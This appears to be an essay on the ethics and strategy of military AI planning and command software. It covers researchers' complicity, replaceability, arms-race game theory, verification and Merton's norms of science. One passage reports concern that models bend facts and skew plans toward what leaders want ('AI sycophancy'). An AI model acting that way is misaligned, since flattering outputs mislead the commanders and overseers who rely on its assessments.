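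The memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 orders an updated version of this directive. According to the White House, it also requires AI systems to be robust and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use them. That accountability does not give staff time to check 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the memorandum names no office to make sure the systems are reliable and directs no money to that work, yet calls for new models to be in use within a month.

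International commitments are weaker still. Nearly 60 states supported the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US launched in 2023, by October 2024. It urges them to train personnel to understand the limits of AI and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding. A draft from UN talks in May 2025 also calls for measures against automation bias, but those talks concern autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has received comparatively little attention, even though it raises many of the same legal problems.

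The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus identifies a more practical gap: no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would have an advantage over most proposals about human control, because an investigation could begin without proof that AI was at fault.

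## Is a researcher responsible for what a military does with the work?

After a wrongful strike, investigators would question the commander and the officer who approved the target. They might also question the engineer who built the planning software, but probably not the mathematician whose algorithm the engineer found in a journal. Researchers who refuse military work often believe that people like the engineer and the mathematician share the responsibility. Philosophers call this complicity, meaning moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong.

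The argument from complicity has four premises:

1. The military's use of the work is wrong.
2. The research contributes to that use.
3. The researcher could have foreseen it.
4. She could have done otherwise.

If all four hold, she bears some responsibility, but they don't determine how much. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, distinguish a contributor from a full partner, who commits the wrong jointly with others and answers for all of it. They also exclude people whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong long after it happened. They grade a contribution by how close it was to the wrong, how reversible it was and how often it occurred.

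### Three people behind one strike

Suppose the corps at the river follows a plan that its software proposed, shells a street full of civilians for little military gain, and kills several hundred people. A contractor built the planning tool for the army, using a general planning algorithm that a theorist published years ago and that delivery companies also use. The plans are written up by a language model that a model trainer at an AI company helped make for the general public.

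The strike was plainly wrong, but none of the three was deciding whether to order a strike. The contractor was deciding whether to build a tool for this army, which might use it to defend the country for ten years and also to commit one atrocity. She had to judge the army's likely conduct as a whole, and a pacifist may judge that differently from someone who accepts defensive wars. Both armies at the river can use the theorist's algorithm, as can the hospitals that treat the wounded, so it has no single use to judge right or wrong. The language model has just as many uses, but its maker can choose its customers.

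The contractor clearly contributed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's 2013 book, counts consultants as full partners in the wrong if they install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The contractor would be a full partner only if she had shared a plan to shell civilians. The theorist is more like the summary's example of a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm and so contributes to later harm, perhaps without blame. The model trainer is harder to classify because her model helped write this plan, but she was one of many people who trained it, and the corps could have bought a competitor's model.

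As for foresight, the philosopher Heather Douglas discusses experiments that make viruses more dangerous in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* She argues that researchers cannot excuse themselves by saying that they intended no misuse and that security is someone else's job. That standard fits the contractor, who knows her customer is an army, and the model trainer, now that the Pentagon openly uses commercial models for planning. It seems too strict for the theorist. Anyone can see how a more contagious virus might kill people, but the theorist can foresee only that some army will one day use her algorithm to plan something, just as the inventor of a better battery could foresee that some army will use it.

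Whether a person could have done otherwise depends on how bad the consequences of refusing would be. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. Losing a job is rarely as bad as that, although some people feel they have little choice. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most cared more about factors such as pay, location and workplace culture than about ethical issues. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them often said they did so for the money or because unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid, and one said they would "take an internship from Satan" rather than become homeless.

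The sample is small, and people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so other students may care even less. Fear of homelessness is a good excuse for someone who faces eviction, but not for an experienced engineer with three other offers. The theorist could have chosen not to publish, but then the hospitals would not have had the algorithm either.

Since these tests rarely give a clean yes or no, it helps to have a measure of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* presents theirs as a formula:

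Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and how much she knew. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential her part was and how close it was to the harm. In the invented scores below, the badness of the strike is 100 and shared purpose is zero, since none of the three wanted civilians to die.

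| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Model trainer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Theorist | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The exact figures are arbitrary, because nobody knows how to measure a moral contribution, but it matters that they are multiplied. The contractor scores four times as high as the theorist on responsibility and 15 times as high on contribution, so she gets 60 times the blame. Blame also rises in proportion to how bad the outcome is. If the theorist had made an equally remote contribution to something a hundred times worse than this strike, her score would be 40, more than the contractor's.

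### The implicated scientist

In *The implicated scientist*, the AI researchers Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) prefer not to assign blame. They borrow the idea of the implicated subject from the scholar Michael Rothberg. Implicated subjects "contribute to, inhabit, inherit or benefit from regimes of domination" without starting or controlling them.

The theorist, for example, has never heard of the corps and is guilty of nothing it did. But if military interest in planning has helped pay for her field, her salary and her conference trips, she benefits from a system that produces weapons, and her standing gives her some power to change it. Implication, unlike guilt, describes the position she is in rather than what she has done. That position may change during her career, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want her to ask what she can do from there.

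AI research is linked to weapons in several ways. Military money has supported the field since the 1960s. In the 1980s the US made dual use a deliberate strategy, with civilian and military researchers developing technology together. Large technology companies now contribute about a quarter of the papers at AI conferences and also work with armies and weapons makers. Google and Lockheed Martin, for example, have announced a collaboration on generative AI. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes armed drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research, and Helsing's researchers have co-authored papers at major AI conferences.

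These links are good evidence that AI research as a whole contributes to weapons development, but they do not show that any particular paper did. They therefore cannot establish that an individual researcher contributed to a particular wrong. Almost everyone is also implicated in some way. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in Lockheed Martin benefits from weapons too, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that most people are implicated in several unjust systems. A researcher who accepts that she is implicated still needs some other reason to turn down one project and take another.

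Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend that researchers avoid military funding and collaborations when they can, and otherwise examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to "sabotage" those agendas through collective action. "Sabotage" could mean anything from a public strike to tampering with software, and secretly weakening a planning tool might get civilians killed. They also favour unions, petitions, whistleblowing and campaigns for international rules, and cite the Google employees' protest against Project Maven as a prominent example. They recognise that tenured professors can do more than junior researchers, and that foreign students may risk more.

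They also want the field to give up its universal model of intelligence and build narrow tools based on local knowledge. This seems unlikely to keep armies away, because a narrow model that understands one region's dialect is what an intelligence analyst needs.

*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that an engineer whose company's algorithm helps to target civilians in Gaza has a personal responsibility to resist or blow the whistle, and is at fault for keeping silent. The claim is convincing for an engineer who knows what the system does. Secrecy will keep many others from finding out, but it does not excuse someone who avoids asking.

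### Does the argument reach planning and logistics?

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia limit their study to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, automated targeting and, to a lesser extent, surveillance. Many of their colleagues seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics. The survey had no question about software that proposes plans, and it predates the use of language models in command systems.

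Logistics may not deserve such a low figure. The guns at the river cannot fire without shells, so the person who schedules the deliveries is as essential as the person who lists the targets. But her work is further from the deaths, and the same trucks may also evacuate the wounded.

The moral question also depends on the type of work. Someone who builds a targeting tool has to ask how the army chooses its targets. Someone who builds a supply system supports the whole campaign, so she has to ask whether the war itself is just. In an unjust invasion, a fuel schedule contributes to a wrong even if every strike obeys the law of war. A planning tool raises both questions, because the same program may be used to plan troop movements and select targets.

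### Forge's case against weapons research

John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks that nobody should design weapons. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people unless doing so prevents at least as much harm. He applies the same test to anyone who provides new means to harm. A weapon's primary purpose, meaning what it is designed to do, is to kill or injure. The designer cannot know where or when others will use it, because a design can remain in use after the war it was made for and spread to other countries. Forge concludes that designers can never have good reason to believe that their work will have only justified uses.

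Forge thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but tanks of the same design later helped suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Mikhail Kalashnikov began his research in 1941, and factories in at least ten countries have since made his rifle. Forge thinks a designer is always responsible for providing a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to expect her weapon to be used in the conflict where they happened. He therefore does not blame Kalashnikov for every death caused by the rifle.

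Forge's argument does not assume pacifism, according to a summary of his 2019 book. His earlier article, *The Morality of weapons research*, did not treat the duty to refuse as absolute.

Forge's later argument has a gap. His principle requires a design to prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but his conclusion relies on a stricter test, that every use must be justified. A tank that helped to stop the German invasion and later killed people in Budapest may still have prevented far more harm than it caused. Forge could answer that no designer in 1940 could have predicted that, but nobody could have predicted the consequences of refusing either. He avoids this difficulty by holding that people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm, and many people will disagree.

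It is also unclear whether planning software counts as a weapon. Forge says weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. When a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because she designed it to haul goods. A program that assigns battalions to roads looks more like the truck. However, in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, Forge (2014) also includes the "ancillary structures" of weapons, and a platform that sends fire orders to artillery arguably qualifies. Whether Forge's argument covers the contractor would therefore depend on what her tool does, but it would not cover the general algorithm or the general-purpose model.

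Forge's worry about designs that remain usable after the war they were made for applies most to the theorist, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. The contractor's tool depends on one army's data and needs regular updates, and an AI company can stop serving a customer.

### Just wars, elected governments and distance

Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales, Forge's opponent in the debate, replies that states settle some of their hardest conflicts by force, so capable people should help to make weapons better. For example, a weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort an attack. Galliott even suggests that refusing to help can be wrong.

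A just war of defence is a hard case for Forge. If a country may use tanks against an invader, someone must have designed those tanks, and by Forge's account that person acted wrongly. He says there would be no such weapons if everyone agreed to a ban, but that doesn't help a country whose neighbour has not agreed. Galliott's reply, however, supports only designing weapons for an army that will probably fight justly, and it doesn't oblige every qualified person to do so. The designer must also consider what the next government might do with her work.

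Galliott adds that if the public does not endorse a war, politicians are to blame for it, not designers. An election gives an engineer some reason to accept her government's judgement about whether to fight, but much less reason to trust a classified targeting tool that voters have never heard of. A published algorithm is also available to governments that nobody elected. And a minister's responsibility does not remove the engineer's, since two people can both be to blame for the same wrong. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, calls it morally unjustifiable that developers are central to the AI business but marginal as moral agents.

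Distance from the harm is a better reason to reduce blame. Galliott objects that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility. Forge replies that blame has degrees even though responsibility does not, so the two disagree less about remote contributions. A researcher choosing a project mainly wants to know how much blame she risks.

Still, people can use their distance from the military's use of their work as a reason not to examine it. Abdalla and colleagues cite a study by Widder and Nafus in which software engineers saw the ethical effects of their work as too far removed from it. If the theorist, the model trainer and the contractor all think this way, none of them will check what their work does when an army combines it.

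### What if someone else would do it?

Another reply is that if one person refuses the work, someone else will do it. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, put it bluntly in 2002 when he said that if Britain stopped supplying arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*).

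MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates replaceability with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, her substitute would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. The same calculation applies to harm. Suppose the contractor's tool would lead to 100 wrongful deaths over its lifetime, and a substitute would do the job 90 percent as well. If harm rises in proportion to quality, the substitute's tool leads to 90 deaths, and the researcher's refusal prevents ten.

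Harm may not rise with quality, however, so the 90 percent figure is of little use until we know what she does better than the substitute. If she would make the tool more accurate, her version might pick 40 wrong targets in 1,000 where the substitute's picks 50, and her refusal would add ten mistakes. If she would make it faster, her version might lead to many more strikes, and refusing could prevent more than ten deaths.

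Even on the original numbers, ten deaths are a good reason to turn down a job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) makes this point about harmful work in general. The careers organisation, which MacAskill co-founded, apologised for sometimes presenting the argument too simply. It points out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. If there is a 20 percent chance that the contractor's job stays empty and nobody builds the tool, her refusal prevents an expected 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 deaths. The substitute also has to leave another job, which might be at a hospital or at a different arms company.

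Talent is scarcer in some cases than in others. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews in which nobody called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm, and concludes that ethical concerns will probably not limit the Pentagon's access to commercial technology much. This suggests that the Pentagon can often replace a company that refuses, although the interviews predate Anthropic's 2026 contract dispute with it. The interviews are weaker evidence about a specialist whom only a few other people could replace.

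The effect of a refusal also depends on how many other people refuse. If each replacement is 90 percent as good as the person before, one refusal leaves 90 percent of the original quality, five leave 59 percent and ten leave 35 percent. Some projects also need a minimum number of specialists. If a project needs five and only eight exist, three refusals may hardly slow it, but a fourth stops it. The first three people could be replaced when they refused, but the fourth refusal would not have stopped the project without theirs.

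Collective refusal depends on what researchers expect of each other. If enough of them expect refusal to be useless and therefore don't refuse, it will fail. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its authors took their worries about military and surveillance uses of AI to more established colleagues, and came away thinking that these colleagues saw the tools as inevitable and ethics mainly as a matter of small improvements.

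Another objection rests on personal responsibility rather than on the numbers. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is offered a job making chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thinks George still has a strong reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. If George took the job, he would lose his integrity by acting against a conviction that helps make him who he is.

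MacAskill answers that many people have no such conviction about their work, and that a conviction may rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* notes a related criticism of Williams, that people can identify with foolish or ill-informed commitments. Integrity therefore gives George a reason to refuse, but gives none to an engineer who sees nothing wrong with the work.

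MacAskill's own defence of controversial careers does not fit the contractor well either. He thinks jobs at companies involved in the arms industry can be worth taking, but mainly for people who donate much of their pay and do no more harm than their replacement would. He also gives weight to whether the harm is an unintended side effect, but deaths are an intended result of software that selects people to attack. His model is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the money on saving 1,200 Jews. Unlike a contractor who does her best to make the tool work, Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly.

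80,000 Hours makes a harsher comparison, arguing that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. This overstates the contractor's guilt, because she is further from the killing, but it shows why a contribution isn't innocent just because someone else would have made it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, having a substitute makes her part less essential, which reduces her blame without removing it.

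Researchers can also act on their responsibility through arms control, not only through refusal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that they should take a leading role in it, including technical work on how states could verify each other's compliance. For the theorist, who can keep her algorithm from one army only by keeping it from everyone, this might do more good than not publishing. But verification needs people who understand military systems, and some of those people will have learned by building such systems.

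## Would the world be safer if researchers abstained?

If every AI researcher in one country refused to work on planning and command software, none of them would share the blame for what an army did with it, but people might be no safer. Their safety would depend on how dangerous fast planning is and on what the country's rivals did.

### Less time to find a mistake

The main practical argument for abstaining is that faster planning lets armies make more moves before anyone discovers a mistake. If a shell from a training exercise lands on a border post, investigators might need a day to establish that it was an accident. Two armies that each take twelve hours to plan a response can make two moves between them in that day, but software that cuts the planning to an hour would let them make 24.

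In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to alert the leadership, but he decided it was a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of a US national laboratory ask whether military AI would leave room for that kind of disobedience. Nikita Gryazin writes more generally in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that "time has always been the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis".

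Some military authors see an advantage in leaving the enemy less time to decide. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that a military gains more by acting quickly with AI than by keeping to "the more lethargic pace of norm development". She adds that such AI can "compress opportunities for political intervention". She presumably means intervention by the adversary's politicians, but a government's own ministers could also have less time to intervene. She supports legal and ethical limits, and thinks they work better when engineers build them into the software than when outsiders review it afterwards.

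A second argument for abstaining is that rivals match each other's systems, so neither gains much and both have less time to decide. Fujimoto and Benz, building on a warning about arms races by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, expect commanders to find AI faster and perhaps cheaper than people, until not adopting it seems irresponsible. The best evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examines requests that the Chinese military published to attract suppliers. Many of the requests sought ways to counter American strengths at sea and in space. The study in turn recommends that the US reform its procurement and experiment faster, partly because China is doing so.

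The argument that cheaper planning makes war easier to start is weaker. Planning accounts for a tiny part of the money and lives lost in a war, so making it cheaper should hardly change a government's decision. A better version of the argument is that AI planning could make leaders overconfident. A leader who can order a new plan every few minutes can keep asking until one predicts a quick victory, and the software may skew its plans toward what the leader wants. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the Chinese military's newspaper called models that bend facts to fit their users' biases a "severe threat". An accurate planning tool could have the opposite effect by showing the leader that an invasion would fail.

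### Deterrence and democracy

Those who favour contributing reply that a country without good software invites attack. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, put it this way: "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section in which this sentence appears, and that they edited it.)

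Command software could plausibly deter attacks by helping defenders plan quickly. An attacker chooses the date and can plan for months, while the defender may have only hours, so fast planning is often worth more to the defender. An attacker who expects a quick and competent defence has less reason to begin. But the software also helps an invader replan when the first plan fails. It can deter only enemies who know about it, and they can copy it. Fujimoto and Benz quote two historians of nuclear strategy, who note that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", so nobody can count any wars the software prevents.

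The democratic version of the argument is that refusal disarms only countries where people are free to refuse. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point about treaties. They expect that rules on AI "will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States", whereas the Chinese Communist Party will make sure nobody obeys them in China. A custom among scientists would be even easier to ignore, because no court would enforce it.

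They also say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and would gain from slowing the leader. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), about a third of the countries at a February summit agreed on how to govern AI in warfare, but neither China nor the US joined them. If China wanted agreements mainly to break them, it would have had little to lose by joining this one.

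Chinese research institutions seem to have some choice about whether to do military AI work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that institutions without well-documented defence links bid for military AI contracts and win some of them. An army that could order every laboratory to help would have less need to advertise for bids. An individual scientist in one of those laboratories may still have no safe way to object in public, and a petition like the one at Google would be far more dangerous in China.

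The argument also assumes that the democracy will use its advantage for defence. That assumption is more convincing for a country with a hostile army on its border than for one planning a distant air campaign, and a researcher usually can't choose which kind of country will use her software.

### How far has China got?

The case for contributing would change if China were far ahead or far behind in military AI. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's military, dating from 2023 and 2024. Some were for software that predicts unrest and political tension from news and social media, and others were for help allocating resources and setting military objectives. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne systems at once.

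Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, had no access to classified documents, and did not try to count the requests by purpose. Outsiders cannot check their quotations because the documents are no longer online. The study is good evidence of broad interest but provides little evidence about what works.

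Claims about systems already in use are harder to trust. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) relays a journal paper in which researchers with military links describe an AI agent that supports battalion commanders. The headline claim is a 43 percent advantage in decision speed. Faster decisions are not necessarily better, as the American DASH trials showed, and the developers were reporting on their own product.

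China's leaders want more military AI. In *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, Varma (2026) reports that President Xi told the Politburo in July 2026 that the armed forces should gradually build an "intelligent military system". Sizov (2026) reports, in the Ukrainian article *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*, that a major general who heads an army engineering university wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The military's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept.

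China's reasons for wanting this software make an agreement on it harder. Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese military wants decision support partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers, and The Decoder reports that it also wants to make up for limited combat experience. A country that is behind in AI may welcome a general slowdown, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but if its officers are also weaker, it has a particular reason to keep planning software.

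### A game between two states

Game theory can show when restraint benefits a state. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's by a number that represents the intensity of the rivalry. Suppose two states, West and East, each decide whether to build fast command software. Building it adds 4 points to a state's capability, and the rivalry multiplier is 1. Each state that builds it also lowers both states' security by 1 point, because there is less time to correct mistakes.

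If only West builds, it gets 4 − 1 = 3 points, and East gets −4 − 1 = −5. If both build, their capabilities cancel out and each gets −2 from the danger. In each cell, West's result comes first.

| | East holds back | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| **West holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **West builds** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

East and West each score higher by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get −2, although both would get 0 if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If West's researchers all refuse and nobody replaces them, West drops from −2 to −5 and East rises from −2 to 3.

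However, the refusal lowers the shared danger from 2 points to 1. Someone who cares only about accidental war could welcome it. A defender of democracy would answer that East may use its lead to invade.

The result depends on how large the danger is. If each state that builds lowered both states' scores by more than 4 points, each would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. People who expect fast command software to cause catastrophic escalation are in effect claiming that the loss is that large. The simulated crises with language models are a reason to take this claim seriously, but the size of the loss can't be derived from them.

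Restraint by one side might also reassure the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage through AI and wants to convince its rival that it won't abuse that advantage, since the rival might otherwise attack first. A mass refusal by researchers could reassure a rival if it limited what their government could do. The rival would have little reason to feel reassured if the government hired other people to do the work.

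Now suppose West and East agree to hold back and let each other inspect. Inspectors catch a cheat 80 percent of the time, early enough for the other state to build as well, which leaves both at −2. The other 20 percent of the time, the cheat succeeds and gets 3, while the honest state gets −5. On average, the cheat gets 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, and the honest state gets 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2.6.

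| | East holds back | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| **West holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **West builds** | −1, −2.6 | −2, −2 |

If East holds back, West now does best to hold back too, because holding back gives it 0 and building gives it −1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. But if West expects East to build, it still does better by building (−2) than by holding back (−2.6). The arms race is therefore stable as well, and inspection alone does not end it.

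With these payoffs, inspectors must catch more than 60 percent of cheats. If a successful cheat gained 8 points instead of 3, they would have to catch more than 80 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes from its model of two blocs that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the smallest gain to the first state to break it. It is unclear how large that gain would be for planning software, because a state could start up a hidden program overnight, but the XVIII Airborne Corps needed years of exercises to make good use of Maven.

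### Can anyone inspect planning software?

The second table applies only if inspectors can identify what they are looking for. During the Cold War, one treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a device that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. No instrument can do this for a planning algorithm.

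*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the feasibility of arms control agreements depends on how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and on how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Agreement is hardest in the "dead zone", where both problems occur. Among the 24 military technologies studied, states almost never reached agreements on those in the dead zone, such as drones and cyber weapons. This pattern is plausible, but it may be less clear than it looks because Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves and knew how the negotiations had ended.

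Planning software seems to belong in the dead zone for arms control. Delivery companies and armies use the same scheduling methods, and one platform may handle targets, fuel and leave requests. To check that a headquarters was not using AI to plan, inspectors would have to watch its staff at work and would see their war plans, which are among a military's most closely guarded secrets.

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns something easier to see, the large data centres that train new models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a rule that the US and China must declare every training run above a certain size. Even then, he expects each side to fear that inspectors were spying and restrict what they could see. Opponents of the agreement could use the resulting doubts about compliance to demand more intrusive inspections. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections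 a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the US wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

A limit on training would also not cover much planning software. COA-GPT, for example, planned battles using a commercial model without retraining it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military systems. They hypothesize that more computing power increases risk more predictably in those systems, and they propose research to test this. The example of COA-GPT counts against the hypothesis for planning tools.

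Treaties without working inspections have a mixed record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the ban on biological weapons has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The chemical weapons treaty allows surprise inspections on request, but no state had ever requested one. The ban on lasers that permanently blind people has worked remarkably well, according to *AI and Arms Control*. That paper argues that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that rules for specific uses have potential. Planning software is a harder case than blinding lasers because it is not a distinct weapon and many officers think armies can't do without it.

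So the first table is more accurate for planning software in general. The second may apply to narrow promises about visible conduct, such as keeping missiles off high alert or announcing exercises in advance.

### The Nobel laureates' appeal

In July 2026 more than 200 people met near Rome for an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. They included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). James Muller, who co-founded an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, told the assembly that individual nations could not counter the danger (Muller, 2026, *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*).

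*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration by participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for governments and companies to make possible a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, with verification. It also urges governments, developers and researchers to show restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications", but it doesn't list those applications or call on anyone to refuse military work. The word "reckless" is also open to interpretation, so a government could say that its own use of AI to summarise warnings for a president is careful.

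The appeal's call for verified restraint on all sides relies on the second table. Gryazin, whose commentary appeared eleven days later, replies that states can dismantle warheads but not a general-purpose technology that is already part of intelligence work and military planning. He would start with measures that need no treaty, such as hotlines that cover AI incidents and notice of exercises with autonomous systems. He also says leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

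Specialists convened by the scientists' organisation Pugwash the day before the assembly reached a partly different view. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the difficulty of verification should not hold up agreement on basic norms, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That is sensible for a rule that nearly every government says it supports, but it would be riskier for one that gives a large advantage to whoever breaks it.

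An earlier assembly issued a declaration in 2025 asking scientists to put pressure on political leaders, and 129 laureates have now signed it. One person interviewed for Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks* said that the declaration had not yet "changed the dial".

### Influence from the inside

Emelia Probasco spoke at the assembly in favour of engagement. She operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile defence system in the US military at 26, and now studies Maven. In remarks that CSET published, she said that military decision-making is already flawed and that AI should help correct this by supporting human judgement. Officers often choose a plan with little information or time. She imagines them working with ten or more AI models, each producing scenarios that challenge the officers' assumptions. She warns that a single model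 with an objective tone could skew the discussion.

Probasco also separates finding evidence from judging it. She finds it highly problematic for software to answer "yes" when a soldier asks whether a strike is lawful, but thinks software could help by finding more evidence for the soldier to consider. She says an army can choose what to do with the time it saves. This is the best answer to the argument about lost time, but an arms race limits that choice, because while one staff reflects, its enemy may use the time it has saved to attack first.

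Careful people can clearly improve a system, as the soldiers and developers who corrected Maven's algorithms did, but the army already wanted better accuracy. There is little good evidence that insiders can get an army to give up something it wants, such as a faster pace of strikes. In 2026 the Pentagon cut key posts among its own specialists in protecting civilians, who were insiders too.

Researchers who take defence money do not always stay quiet. The Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes how Erskine brought her defence-funded research on AI and decisions to go to war to the assembly, and joined discussions on drafting its declaration. Daley uses the Group of Scientific Experts to show that technical work can come before political agreement. The group spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear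 explosions, and these methods later became part of the system for verifying a complete test ban. But the group had an established arms control process to work with, and its task was to verify limits on weapons, not to make weapons more humane.

These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have compared military systems built with conscientious objectors on the team to those built without them. Secrecy would make that comparison difficult. Before accepting a job in order to change such a system, a researcher could at least ask for one example of a function the customer dropped because an employee objected.

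## What does military money do to AI research?

Someone could believe that military planning software makes the world safer and still object to universities building it. Armies have to keep secrets, but science depends on people publishing their results and finding each other's mistakes.

### Merton's four norms

Military work can strain all four of the norms that the American sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the classic account of what scientists expect of each other. Merton inferred the norms from scientists' writings and customs, and from what made them indignant.

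| Norm | What it asks of scientists | Possible strain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared results (Merton called this "communism") | Publish findings, which belong to everyone | Classification, or a sponsor's right to hold back papers |
| Universalism | Judge claims and careers without regard to nationality, race or religion | Security clearances, export rules, sanctions |
| Disinterestedness | Answer to expert peers, who keep private interests in check | A sponsor who needs the project to look successful |
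| Organised scepticism | Test claims before accepting them | Too few people with access to the evidence |

Suppose a defence agency offers two grants to the theorist whose planning algorithm the corps uses at the river. One pays her to improve the algorithm and lets her publish everything. The other pays her more to adapt it to the army's own data, but allows the agency to hold back her papers. If she takes the second grant, other researchers may be unable to build on her results or find her errors.

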